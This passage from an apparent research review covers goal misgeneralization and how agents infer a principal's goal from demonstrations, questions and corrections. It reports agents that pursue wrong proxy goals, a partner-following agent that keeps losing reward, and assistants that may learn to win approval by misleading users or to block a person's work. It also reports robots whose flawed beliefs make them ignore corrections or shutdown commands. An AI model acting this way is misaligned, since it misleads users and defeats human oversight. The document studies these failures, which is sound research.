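The preference for shape is not universal, since Langosco and colleagues' maze agent chose the gem by its colour. But Brown and Young could predict preferences within this set-up. Their model represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how each stage of training changes them. Fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance. A version that considered only the last goal did considerably worse. One that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so most of the effect of training history came from which goals had occurred rather than their order.

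Each agent was trained only once, so some differences between agents may be due to chance. Still, the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that varied environments lead an agent to the intended goal. The agents' preferences depended on the network's biases and on earlier goals, even though the mazes changed every time.

### More competent failures

Randomization could make matters worse if it improves an agent's skills but leaves it with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incapable agent only causes accidents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a similar warning from Ngo and colleagues about methods that make an agent's capabilities more robust without correcting its goal.

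In-context adaptation is such a capability. An agent that can't adapt to a slippery floor in the red-door maze may never reach any object, and its designers will notice, while one that adapts will reach the wrong object. In mazes where the nearest red object is also a door, adapting only helps. The overall harm depends on how often the two goals diverge and how bad the wrong outcome is.

Variation in training can also correct the goal a policy pursues, if it includes the features that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end, agents learned to run to the end and generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere, even though the training levels were procedurally generated and varied widely in other ways. Placing the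 coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Varying the goal's location within a limited region partly corrects an agent's reliance on location. In a maze version, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region near one corner. As the region grew, agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in a similar way, but only in their distinguishing levels. Domain randomization then failed for every region size, while regret-based selection sometimes succeeded.

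This reply is convincing for coins and cheese, where the relevant feature is easy to vary and the reward stays correct when that feature changes. Both conditions could fail in a more complex task. Designers who never thought about separating the coin from the end of the level might not build a generator that can do it, and their reward might be wrong in the cases they overlooked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but say that such a reward may not exist in practice. They hope that more capable AI systems will also be better at finding high-regret levels, but training on those levels would still require a correct reward.

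### The same mazes with memory

None of these maze experiments tests whether an agent can infer its goal during use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let their agents see the whole level and replaced the recurrent part of the network with an ordinary layer, which left the agents without memory. Brown and Young's agents had no memory either. The results therefore show which goal the training stored in the weights. An agent with memory might start with the wrong goal and correct it.

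Testing this would require the same levels, but with a memory-based policy, several trials in each maze, and the reward as an input. Suppose an episode has five trials and 1% of the levels are distinguishing. The table compares three possible policies, assuming each successful trial is worth 1.

| Policy | Loss on a distinguishing level | Average loss per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the corner | 5 | 0.05 |
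| Go to the corner, then look for the cheese if no reward arrives | 1 | 0.01 |
| Always go to the cheese | 0 | 0 |

Learning to switch recovers four fifths of the lost reward. Storing the right goal would then add little, so training might well produce an agent that keeps the proxy as its first guess. Researchers should therefore score the first trial separately from later ones. *From Memories to Maps* already plots its agents' performance against the number of rewards they have received in context, which would be a natural measure here.

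An agent that switches may have learned a fixed routine of trying the corner and then the cheese, rather than inferring its goal. To find out, researchers could reward a third object in the test mazes and compare agents whose rewarded object varied during training with agents whose rewarded object was always the cheese.

To test whether inferring physics helps agents infer the goal, some agents should also train with hidden changes in how the floor responds to their movements, and others with a fixed floor. If learning to infer physics helps, the agents trained on changing floors should correct their goal in fewer trials. If it doesn't, they should only reach the corner more reliably. Agents that receive no reward signal should not correct their goal in either case, because physics alone gives no evidence about the goal when the two vary independently. For this comparison, every trial must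 last equally long, because an early end would reveal the goal, as in the navigation task with hidden wind.

Researchers could adapt existing meta-training methods for this. For example, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models on games such as Minesweeper and Wordle and tests them on an unfamiliar maze.

Regret-based selection would be harder to combine with memory. If the agent can't see which of two objects brings reward, no policy can go straight to the right one every time, so some regret is unavoidable. The guarantee of Abdel Sadek and colleagues then weakens, because training no longer pushes the policy to improve on levels where its regret is already below that unavoidable amount. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can then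 stall, because selection keeps returning levels on which the policy can't improve further. Their refinement continues to improve the policy on the other levels. A first experiment could avoid the problem by drawing levels at random and varying only the share of distinguishing levels.

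## Inferring a principal's goal from demonstrations

One way to give an agent practice at inferring its goal is to vary the goal between training tasks and show the agent a demonstration by the principal, the person whose goal it is meant to serve. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw a goal and a layout at random.
2. Show the agent a demonstration by someone pursuing that goal.
3. Place the agent in a different layout with the same goal, and reward it for achieving what the demonstrator was after.
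4. Repeat with new goals.

An agent that ignores the demonstration will do badly if nothing else reveals the goal. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek et al., 2026) points out that existing robot benchmarks often don't meet this condition. If a scene allows only one sensible task, the robot can work out what to do without the demonstration.

### How much one demonstration reveals

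Bayes' rule gives the belief in a goal g after a demonstration d:

P(g | d) ∝ p(g) · P(d | g).

The second factor requires a model of the demonstrator. If the agent assumed that demonstrators never make mistakes, a single wrong turn could rule out the true goal. Researchers therefore usually assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who takes better paths more often but not always. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form

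P(d | g) = exp(R_g(d)) / Σ_d′ exp(R_g(d′)),

where R_g(d) is the total reward of path d under goal g, and the sum covers every path the demonstrator could have taken.

Suppose a demonstrator in the red-door maze can walk to a red box 4 steps away or a blue door 12 steps away. They get a reward of 2 for reaching what they want and lose 0.1 for each step.

| Path | Reward if they want doors | Probability | Reward if they want red things | Probability |
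|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the blue door | 0.8 | 77% | −1.2 | 6% |
| To the red box | −0.4 | 23% | 1.6 | 94% |

If both goals are equally likely beforehand, a walk to the blue door raises the probability that the goal is a door to 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.06), or 93%. A walk to the red box raises the probability that the goal is something red only to 80%, because someone who wants a door may still walk to the box if it is nearer. As with the intact vase, the agent can judge this evidence only if it knows the environment, in this case the distances.

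### Copying a path or recovering a goal

A demonstration shows both what the demonstrator achieved and how. Animal researchers distinguish imitation, which reproduces body movements, from goal emulation, in which the observer learns the goal of an action (*Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans*, 2025). Researchers can test which of the two a trained agent does by changing the environment after the demonstration so that the demonstrated path fails but the goal is still within reach.

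*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz et al., 2017) trained a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network received one whole demonstration and a single state from the other, and learned to predict the expert's action in that state. Each task was to stack 2 to 10 blocks into particular towers. The network was trained on 140 arrangements and tested on 43 new ones, and the blocks started in different places each time.

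Replaying the arm's movements would fail under these conditions, so the network must have extracted something more abstract, such as which block goes on which. It also seems to have relied on the order of the steps. Although the final state fully identifies the task, a network given the whole demonstration did better on tasks with many stages than one given only the final state. In a six-stage task, the network gave most weight to about six separate moments of the demonstration, which looks like following a list of subgoals. Starting the robot with a later stage already complete would show whether it can also work toward the final arrangement in a different order.

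### Inferring the reward function first

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function that explains the demonstrations, then finds a policy that earns high reward under it. With few demonstrations, many reward functions fit. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took the only non-stop flight, which was at night. Her choices show that she dislikes stops, but not whether she likes or dislikes high prices and night flights. The assistant settles on a reward function that favours high prices and night flights, and books the worst flight available.

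A prior over goals can narrow the options. Xu and colleagues learn one from demonstrations of many related tasks. They look for starting weights θ for a reward network such that a few steps of gradient descent on a new task's demonstrations,

φ = θ − α∇L(θ),

produce a reward function that also explains other demonstrations of that task. Here L measures how poorly the network explains the demonstrations, and α is the step size. Reward functions close to the starting point are easiest to reach, so the starting point acts as a prior. Because the weights change for each new task, this is not in-context adaptation.

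In one set of tasks, an agent had to reach one of three objects, avoid the other two and keep to its preferred terrain. After the demonstrations, the researchers rearranged the objects. Their method worked with few demonstrations. Two networks that received the demonstrations as inputs did well in the original layout but poorly in the new one, which suggests that they had learned the route rather than what the demonstrator wanted.

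The method also inferred pick-and-place tasks in simulated houses. Given five demonstrations, it succeeded on 52% of new tasks in familiar houses, compared with 42% for learning each reward function from scratch and 0.4% for copying actions. The researchers calculated the best policy for each inferred reward function, so the method's score reflects how well it inferred the goal rather than how skilfully an agent pursued it.

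Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) ran a clearer test in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. Their system summarizes a single demonstration in a code and passes the code to both a reward network and a policy. In one task, a point must go around a barrier to reach a target. After the demonstration, the researchers moved the barrier from the left to the right, so the usual route no longer worked. Scores closer to zero are better.

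| Agent | Original barrier | Barrier moved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to imitate | −6.7 | −28.6 |
| Yu and colleagues' policy, used directly | −7.4 | −28.9 |
| New policy trained on their inferred reward | not needed | −9.0 |
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 |

In the changed maze, all the policies used without retraining kept steering toward the right side, including Yu and colleagues' own, which received the same code as the reward network. The code evidently contained enough information to find the target, but the policy had learned to use the code only to choose among familiar routes. The inferred reward led to success only after a new policy had trained by trial and error in the changed maze. The same happened with a simulated four-legged "ant" whose two front legs the researchers shortened and disabled.

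None of these policies had trained with a barrier that moved between the demonstration and the attempt. If it had moved, copying the demonstrated route would have earned them less reward. Randomizing the environment in this way can help agents infer the goal rather than one particular way of reaching it, as long as the goals also vary and the demonstrations reveal them.

### Robots that take a demonstration as a prompt

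Recent robot policies receive the demonstration in the network's context. In a simulated drawing task, Patel and colleagues trained a policy on 2,000 computer-generated drawings, then gave it a demonstration of a new drawing designed by a person. Its error was 81% lower than when a policy was given only a picture of the finished drawing. On a real robot arm, with 1,000 training drawings, the error was 48% lower. The variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each.

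The policy attends to whichever part of the demonstration matches its current progress, using the recording as a series of closely spaced subgoals. This is close to copying a path, which suits drawing because the principal wants that particular path. Patel and colleagues also interrupted the task by returning the canvas to an earlier state. Their policy's error rose by 5.5, while the error of ICRT, a 2025 system that keeps its whole history in context, rose by 10.5.

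In another experiment, the robot learned only three ways of folding a shirt. A language-conditioned version, told in words to fold the shirt from the bottom up, succeeded in all 25 attempts. The version that received a demonstration succeeded in 15. In six of its failures it folded the right sleeve instead, and in the other four one gripper grabbed the bottom while the other folded the left sleeve. With so few tasks, the policy had learned how to fold but could not reliably infer from a demonstration which fold the person wanted.

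*ContextFlow* (2026) reports that its policy matches large models fine-tuned for each task, without fine-tuning on new configurations. This shows that a demonstration can replace retraining, but it doesn't show whether the robot has inferred a goal. *ICLR* (2026), which adds visual reasoning to this kind of imitation, notes that the same actions can serve different objectives in a cluttered scene. For example, a person who moves a cup from a book to a shelf may want the cup put away or the book cleared. Showing the robot a new scene with a plate on the book and the cup on the floor would test which goal it had inferred.

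### AdA with a demonstration in its memory

DeepMind's AdA, which discovers hidden rules by experiment, can also use demonstrations. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, a copy of AdA that had been trained further on the test tasks controlled AdA's body during the first trial, while AdA received its usual observations. AdA then acted alone in the remaining trials. Although it had never trained on demonstrations like this, its median score was higher with a demonstration than without one for every number of trials, but still lower than the demonstrator's.

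The demonstrations helped most with short routes and with tasks that required one or two rules. When a solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and go back to exploring. It also sometimes knocked objects into positions not seen in the demonstration, which left it with no example to follow.

A person's demonstration worked well in the task where AdA had kept exploring the left path although the yellow cube was on the right. On its next trial, AdA went right and scored higher than the person had, so it was not just replaying the person's movements. However, AdA still received an encoding of its goal, so the demonstration only had to show it how to reach the cube. To test whether AdA can infer what a demonstrator wants, researchers would have to train and test it without that encoding.

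### Learning from an expert that comes and goes

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes another DeepMind project, in which an agent watches a separate player and has to discover part of its goal. In a 3D world with coloured spheres, the agent earns 1 point for visiting the correct next sphere in a hidden cycle and loses 1 for visiting a wrong one. The cycle changes every episode, and the agent may follow it in either direction. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

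During training, a scripted expert visits the spheres in the correct order, disappearing and reappearing at random. Because the correct order is a reward parameter, the expert's route is evidence about the goal. The agent receives no reward for following the expert, but researchers added a training objective that made the agent predict the expert's position. Without this objective, the agent failed to learn from the expert.

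The trained agent could remember what it saw. After watching the expert for 900 steps, it kept scoring well on its own for several more periods of the same length. In 1,000 trials where the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions, the agent went in the same direction as the expert in every cycle it completed. This shows that it used information from the expert, but it may have remembered either the order of the colours or a route through space. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest distinguishing these by moving the spheres when the expert disappears and keeping their order the same, but they didn't run that test.

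In a small, empty world with four spheres, agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route, and finally to find the order without the expert, by trying spheres and observing the reward. In more complex worlds, Bhoopchand and colleagues used automatic domain randomization, but measured success differently than in the robot hand work. They widened the ranges when the expert's help improved the agent's score enough, and narrowed them when it improved the score too little. This kept the agent in worlds where relying on the expert was worthwhile, and probably discouraged it from learning to find the order on its own.

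### A partner that leads the agent wrongly

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. In 100 tests in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, the agent kept following its partner and losing points. It scored far worse than a random policy, which would usually score 0 or 1. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent kept repeating a wrong route even after the partner disappeared.

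The agent received its most recent reward as an input, so it had the information to notice the problem. A sensible agent would have followed the partner at first, then started exploring once it was penalized. The agent could still navigate, since it found its way around obstacles to each wrong sphere. When the researchers flipped its view upside down instead, it just got stuck near the edge of the map.

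DeepMind (2022) describes the agent as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent". The failure is more persuasive than many other examples because, as *more examples of goal misgeneralization* explains, nobody had deliberately trained the agent to fail this way. The researchers designed the misleading partner, but not the training that led the agent to follow it.

The agent correctly inferred which order its partner was following, but wrongly assumed that this order earned reward, as it had in every training episode with an expert. Its use of the reward signal may have made sense in training. With a reliable expert nearby, a penalty would normally mean that the agent had entered a wrong sphere by accident, and the best response was to rejoin the expert.

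To separate "follow the partner" from "do what earns reward", training would need to include some misleading partners, whose order does not earn reward. Suppose following a good partner leads to a penalty 5% of the time, through clumsiness, and following a misleading one leads to a penalty 95% of the time. If 10% of training partners are misleading, one penalty raises the probability that the current partner is misleading from 10% to 68%, and a second raises it to 98%. If an ideal agent is trained with no misleading partners, it will keep trusting its partner after any number of penalties.

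The agent's training varied widely, including in the terrain, the obstacles and the order of the spheres, but every expert was nearly perfect. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with noisy experts and experts that have other objectives, so that the agent learns when to copy and when to explore. The first version of their paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), made a similar proposal.

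Such training could introduce a new proxy if the misleading partners looked or moved differently from the reliable ones. The agent might then learn to trust partners of a certain colour instead of checking whether following them earns reward. The agent would also need a reward signal during use, because without one it could not tell that a convincing partner was misleading it.

### Unfamiliar demonstrators and unfamiliar goals

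Even a well-meaning demonstrator can mislead an agent that has the wrong model of people. Suppose the person in the earlier maze example is much more careless than the agent assumes, so that differences in reward affect their choices only a quarter as much. A walk to the blue door should then raise the agent's belief in doors to only 63%, but the agent will still raise it to 93%. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested their agent on recorded human play, but all the recordings came from one member of their own team, so their results are weak evidence of how it would respond to other people.

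An unusual goal is also harder to infer. If only 1% of training demonstrators in that maze had wanted doors, one walk to the blue door would raise the probability that the demonstrator wanted doors to 12%, and a second would raise it to 64%. Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, although their method also worked fairly well with objects that were not in the training tasks. In those tests, the agent still had to reach one object and avoid others, as in training.

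More demonstrations may not help if the prior excludes the true goal. For example, a robot that has learned only goals of the form "reach this object" might watch someone walk around a rug to fetch a cup. The person wants the cup and also wants to keep the rug clean. The detour doesn't help the person reach the cup, so the robot will treat it as noise however often it sees it. The robot can become certain that the person wants the cup and still walk across the rug when it fetches the cup itself.

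## Inferring a principal's goal from feedback and interaction

An agent can keep learning about its goal while it works by asking questions and responding to corrections. The robot that walks across the rug, for example, could have asked its owner about it first, or changed course when the owner objected.

### The assistance game

The standard model of this situation comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the reward

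R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it. The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward. If it sees someone making coffee, it should learn that this person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Because the two share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designers don't have to reward either one separately.

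In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If the human makes two staples, worth 1.02, a robot that assumes the human chose the most valuable pair will infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The second choice loses 0.02 on the human's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The best way to show a robot what you want can therefore differ from the best way to do the task yourself.

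### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent in the red-door maze can go to a blue door or a red box. Reaching the one its principal wants is worth 1, and reaching the other is worth 0. The agent can first ask which one the principal wants, and the answer is right 90% of the time.

| Belief that the principal wants doors | Expected reward without asking | Expected reward after asking | Value of the question |
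|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

When the agent assigns 95% probability to doors, asking the question doesn't help, because neither answer would change what it does. If the principal says "something red", that probability falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 68%, and the agent still goes to the door.

If interrupting the principal reduces the reward by 0.2, the agent should ask about the goal when it is 50% sure of it but not when it is 80% sure. If the same goal applies to three mazes in a row, though, the agent should ask even at 80%, because one answer improves all three attempts and adds 0.3 in total. Watching the principal is useful for the same reason, but the agent has to spend time waiting. An agent trained for only one goal would have no reason to learn to ask or watch.

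Larger assistance games are hard to solve exactly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed for exact solutions, but only for fairly small problems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for games repeated over many rounds. These algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best joint strategy, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Researchers who want a practical assistant therefore usually train a neural network.

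### An assistant that learned to ask

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two recurrent networks together, one as the principal and one as the assistant. The two move around a small grid with ten objects of two kinds. Both gain 1 point for each object of the right kind collected and lose 1 for each of the wrong kind. Only the principal is told which kind is right, and the assistant does not receive the rewards as input, so it has to learn the goal from the principal's behaviour.

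In one version, every move by the principal carried a 0.4-point penalty. A principal working alone averaged 1.2 points, while a principal and an assistant together averaged 3.6, with the assistant collecting most of the objects. The average was 2.0 with a memoryless assistant and 4.0 with one that was told the goal.

In another version, each agent could see only neighbouring cells, and the assistant already knew the goal in half of the tasks. When it didn't know, it learned to move to where the principal could see it. The principal then stepped toward an object only if they should collect it. The agents learned this form of question and answer without anyone programming it. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (2018) also found a benefit from active learning. A learner trained to probe its partner's behaviour later helped with a building task better than one that had only watched.

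Woodward and colleagues then replaced the artificial principal with ten people, who each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. The average score was 3.8 without the assistant and 4.2 with it, compared with 4.6 for an assistant and its original partner. In 12% of games with people, the assistant misread the person's goal and collected only the wrong kind of object. In the other games with people, the average was 4.7, about the same as with the original partner.

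### Building a house from an unseen plan

Earlier assistance games had at most about twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players gain 1 point for each correctly placed or removed block and lose 1 for each mistake. The assistant receives no reward signal during use, so it learns about the plan only from the state of the building and what the person does.

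The first assistants, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks they placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing actions. Its recurrent network learns to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose actions during training. The table shows results on new houses with a simulated person.

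| Assistant | Share of house completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did as well without the search, but a version without recurrent memory contributed nothing useful. Adding goal prediction to PPO as an extra training objective didn't help either. The advantage probably came from using the predictions to choose actions during training, rather than from prediction alone.

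Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator at 1.7, and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when AssistanceZero had built several wrong blocks and they broke one or two, it removed others itself. It had evidently learned to treat a correction as evidence about the rest of the plan, and it did this without updating its weights.

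### Predicting a user's choices from a few examples

Language models can learn a user's preferences in a similar way. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, treat each user as a separate task. The model receives several pairs of responses with the user's choice marked, and then has to predict the user's choice between two responses to a new question. Training minimizes

E_user [ E [ L(new choice | earlier choices) ] ],

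where L is the prediction loss. The same training makes the model more likely to write responses that this user would prefer.

Few datasets contain many choices by each of many people, so Singh and colleagues used language models to invent users, citing domain randomization as their inspiration. Their largest experiment has 1,500 invented users. The users had to be consistent as well as varied, but a vaguely described user might choose a vegan cake in one example and a steakhouse in the next. Whenever a description didn't determine a choice, the generator picked an answer and added the missing preference to the description. This reduced the average uncertainty in a choice from 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a fair coin toss, to 0.13.

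On new invented users, the personalized model's responses beat the original model's 82.6% of the time. Ordinary preference training achieved 72.4%, and putting the user's earlier choices in the prompt achieved 63.2%. When the model wrote a description of the user before answering, its win rate rose to 90.3%, almost the same as when the original model was given the true description.

In a test with 50 real people, the personalized model won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% of comparisons with one fine-tuned on varied responses. The test did not include a model given ordinary preference training, so it can't show how much of this advantage came from personalization. People may have preferred the new responses partly because they were better for everyone. A few choices also give limited information about a user, since eight binary choices can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256,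 kinds of user.

### Simulated people and real people

An assistant trained with simulated people learns how their behaviour relates to their goals. If real people behave differently, it will use the wrong likelihood when it infers their goals from what they do. This probably happened in the 12% of games in Woodward and colleagues' study. The paired agents there developed private habits, such as always making the same first move, and these habits differed between training runs.

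*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant one isn't much better. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a robot can move toward the opposite of the true goal if it is wrong about which options the person had.

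How much a small error matters depends on its form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny, carefully chosen change in a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But they also prove a reassuring bound:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between real and assumed behaviour).

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter, θ* is the true one, and c measures how sharply the evidence favours one parameter over others. The bound requires that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises doesn't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Many natural biases satisfied this condition in the experiments, but a simple navigation problem violates it.

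One remedy is to make the simulated people more realistic. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior. The two that simply maximized reward completed 96% and 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Assistants trained with those two models did worst. The researchers chose a model that combined search with imitation of five recorded people and completed 44% of the house.

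Another is to randomize the human model, as engineers randomize friction. Suppose half of all people answer questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 60% of the time. After three identical answers, an assistant trained only with reliable people will be 99.9% sure of the goal. One trained with both kinds will be

(0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.4³) = 94%

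sure. For someone who is known to be unreliable, the right figure is 77%. The second assistant is still overconfident about that person, but much less so, and if their answers later conflict it can learn that they are unreliable.

Randomizing simulated people works only if they vary in the ways that real people do. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers people who are still finding out what they like. An assistant that assumes they already know can be worse than no assistant, and varying how often simulated people make mistakes wouldn't correct that assumption. Woodward and colleagues proposed training with a population of partners but didn't try it. Singh and colleagues varied their simulated users widely, and their model transferred to real people, but they didn't test whether the variety helped. The case for randomizing human models is plausible but still rests mostly on analogy.

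### Approval and the goal behind it

A person's approval is evidence about their goal, but an assistant may learn to pursue approval instead of the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots. This method rewards responses that people rate highly, so it can reward responses that mislead them.

The same objection applies to few-shot preference training, which teaches a model to predict what a user will choose. For a holiday recommendation, what the user chooses may be nearly the same as what they want. But a user who asks whether a contract is safe to sign may choose a reassuring answer over a correct one, and a model that has learned their preferences will be better at giving the reassuring answer.

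In an assistance game, the reward depends on the goal itself. The Minecraft assistant earns points for blocks that match the plan, whether or not the person notices. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training coding assistants the same way, with tests that the simulated user can't see. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs that the user would miss.

This reply is strong where designers can specify the goal of each training task, but many goals are hard to reduce to a plan or a set of tests. For those, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having another language model judge the result against a written description of the task. An assistant might then learn to satisfy the judge rather than achieve the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues expect less deception because the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would know the goal, but they haven't tested this.

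Approval is also a proxy goal, so training would need to include enough tasks in which the user is pleased with a bad result and the assistant loses reward anyway. Even then, the assistant could pursue the reward itself.

Small changes to the reward can also introduce new problems. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

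*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on what happens next, so that the person can reach many different outcomes. This removes the need to estimate the person's goal and the incentive to win their approval. But influence is also a proxy for what the person wants, and someone who wants a house finished may not want every option kept open.

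### Beliefs too confident to correct

In the maze example, an agent that is more than 90% sure of the goal ignores the principal's answer. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, but a wrong belief can also lead an agent to ignore the answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the belief is not extreme. In its example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack. The person wants a shape that needs the next block at the side. The robot favours another shape, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

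Suppose the robot gives the person's shape a probability of 30%. The person puts a block at the side, which is the only good move for their shape but one of two good moves for the other. The robot's belief in the right shape rises to

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%,

so it puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have completed the same wrong shape from the side. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person does can correct it in time.

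Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot interpret each move as a deliberate signal, chosen by someone who knows how a simpler robot would respond. However, Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that it is worse to treat an ordinary action as a lesson than to treat a lesson as an ordinary action. If a person walks on the pavement beside some grass, a robot that expects a lesson will conclude that the grass is forbidden, although the person may have had no preference. In data from 60 people, robots that took actions at face value inferred the goal at least as well as robots that expected lessons, even when people were trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that reading actions as signals gives people more control over the robot even if its model of them is wrong. That control may justify some loss of accuracy if the alternative is a robot that can't be corrected,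 but this needs testing with people.

A more general reply is to keep the agent uncertain among many possible goals. *MindZero* (2026) notes that a helper does very badly if it commits early to the wrong goal, but is little help if it waits too long. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticizes an earlier system for committing to a single hypothesis, and proposes keeping several and revising them as the person acts. A network learns to do this only if its training includes cases where a goal that seems unlikely at first turns out to be right.

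The agent also has to be able to represent what the person cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that infers preferences from orders. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, such a robot can do better than one that obeys every order. But the robot obeyed too little when its model left out features of the human's goal, and it obeyed more when the model included irrelevant ones. The paper therefore recommends including too many features rather than too few. With one common method of inference, a robot should nearly always obey the first order it receives, so early disobedience suggests that its model is missing something.

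Wide uncertainty about θ doesn't help if the formula that uses θ is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1. Because of a programming error, the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It is uncertain about θ, but it rates the risky action higher for either value, so no order can make it choose the safe one. When θ is 1, the risky action loses 50. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot uses the same formula to decide whether to obey.

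*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will follow shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the human never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Carey instead proposes building the response to a shutdown command directly into the robot, so that it doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs about the goal. In his example this prevents the loss, but only if the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works, because the faulty robot avoids them when it can.

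## Whether learned adaptation amounts to internal optimization

An assistant that removes several wrong blocks after a person breaks one has learned from the correction, although its weights haven't changed. Training has built a second optimizer inside the network only if the network searches for options that meet its own criterion. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether it does so depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone don't establish it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but the designer did the searching, not the cap.

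### Four things an adaptive policy might be doing

People use "learning" and "optimization" for several abilities that are worth keeping apart:

- **Depending on history.** The policy's action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one.
- **Running a learning rule in memory.** The policy's predictions or choices improve as evidence accumulates.
- **Searching over plans.** The policy generates possible courses of action and selects one by its predicted consequences.
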